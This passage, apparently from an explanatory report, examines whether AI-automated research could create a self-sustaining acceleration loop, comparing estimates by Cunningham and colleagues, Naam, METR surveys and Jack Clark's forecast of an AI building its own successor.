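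Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on great insights. Most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and Claude already does this well. If people only had to choose directions, each could guide far more work. But Anthropic accepts that more compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that getting past this limit might take a new architecture.

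### How strong the feedback loop would have to be

Even complete automation of research wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because new ideas may get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

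The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming that both triple each year, the return is 1. Making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient adds an estimated 0.065 points or so to capability, as measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by about 15 per cent, because a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms then leads to about 1 per cent more research effort, which is enough to produce another 1 per cent improvement.

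Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported. They assume AI gave engineers little or no help in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so a fourfold gain works out at about 9 per cent per point, compounded. That would make the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

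The estimate is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably too high, and doing people's tasks faster adds less to research that also needs compute. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and each new point of capability may now add more than earlier ones did. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold and warns that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. A system can also cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, so the speed of recent progress doesn't show whether a system has crossed it.

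An acceleration might also cover only some abilities. AI systems could become superhuman at making algorithms more efficient, because a computer can score the results, while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would be too narrow to count as superintelligence, but a narrow system might still discover the sample-efficient learning method that Forethought hopes for, and progress could then quickly spread to other abilities.

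### How the bottleneck enters forecasts

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues from current data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very fast compared with other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. His range is much more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure, but the gap narrows if their calculation uses a smaller estimate of how much AI helps. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those numbers, the loop would have to be about four to seven times stronger.

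Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of *When AI builds itself*, has forecast much faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 he put a 60 per cent chance on an AI system that could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) answered a different question, giving median chances of 20 and 8 per cent respectively that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

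Two members of Cunningham's team, writing for METR (2026), don't see overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forethought argues that data shortages mainly affect how long an intelligence explosion takes, while Naam argues that the weakness of the loop of AI improving AI affects whether one happens at all.

Clark's forecast doesn't contradict Naam's argument, because a system could build its successor and still be no faster at it than people are. Someone who expects training to give AI systems research judgement soon has a reason to accept Clark's date. They could still agree with Naam if they thought each new generation would have to wait for more chips and longer experiments.
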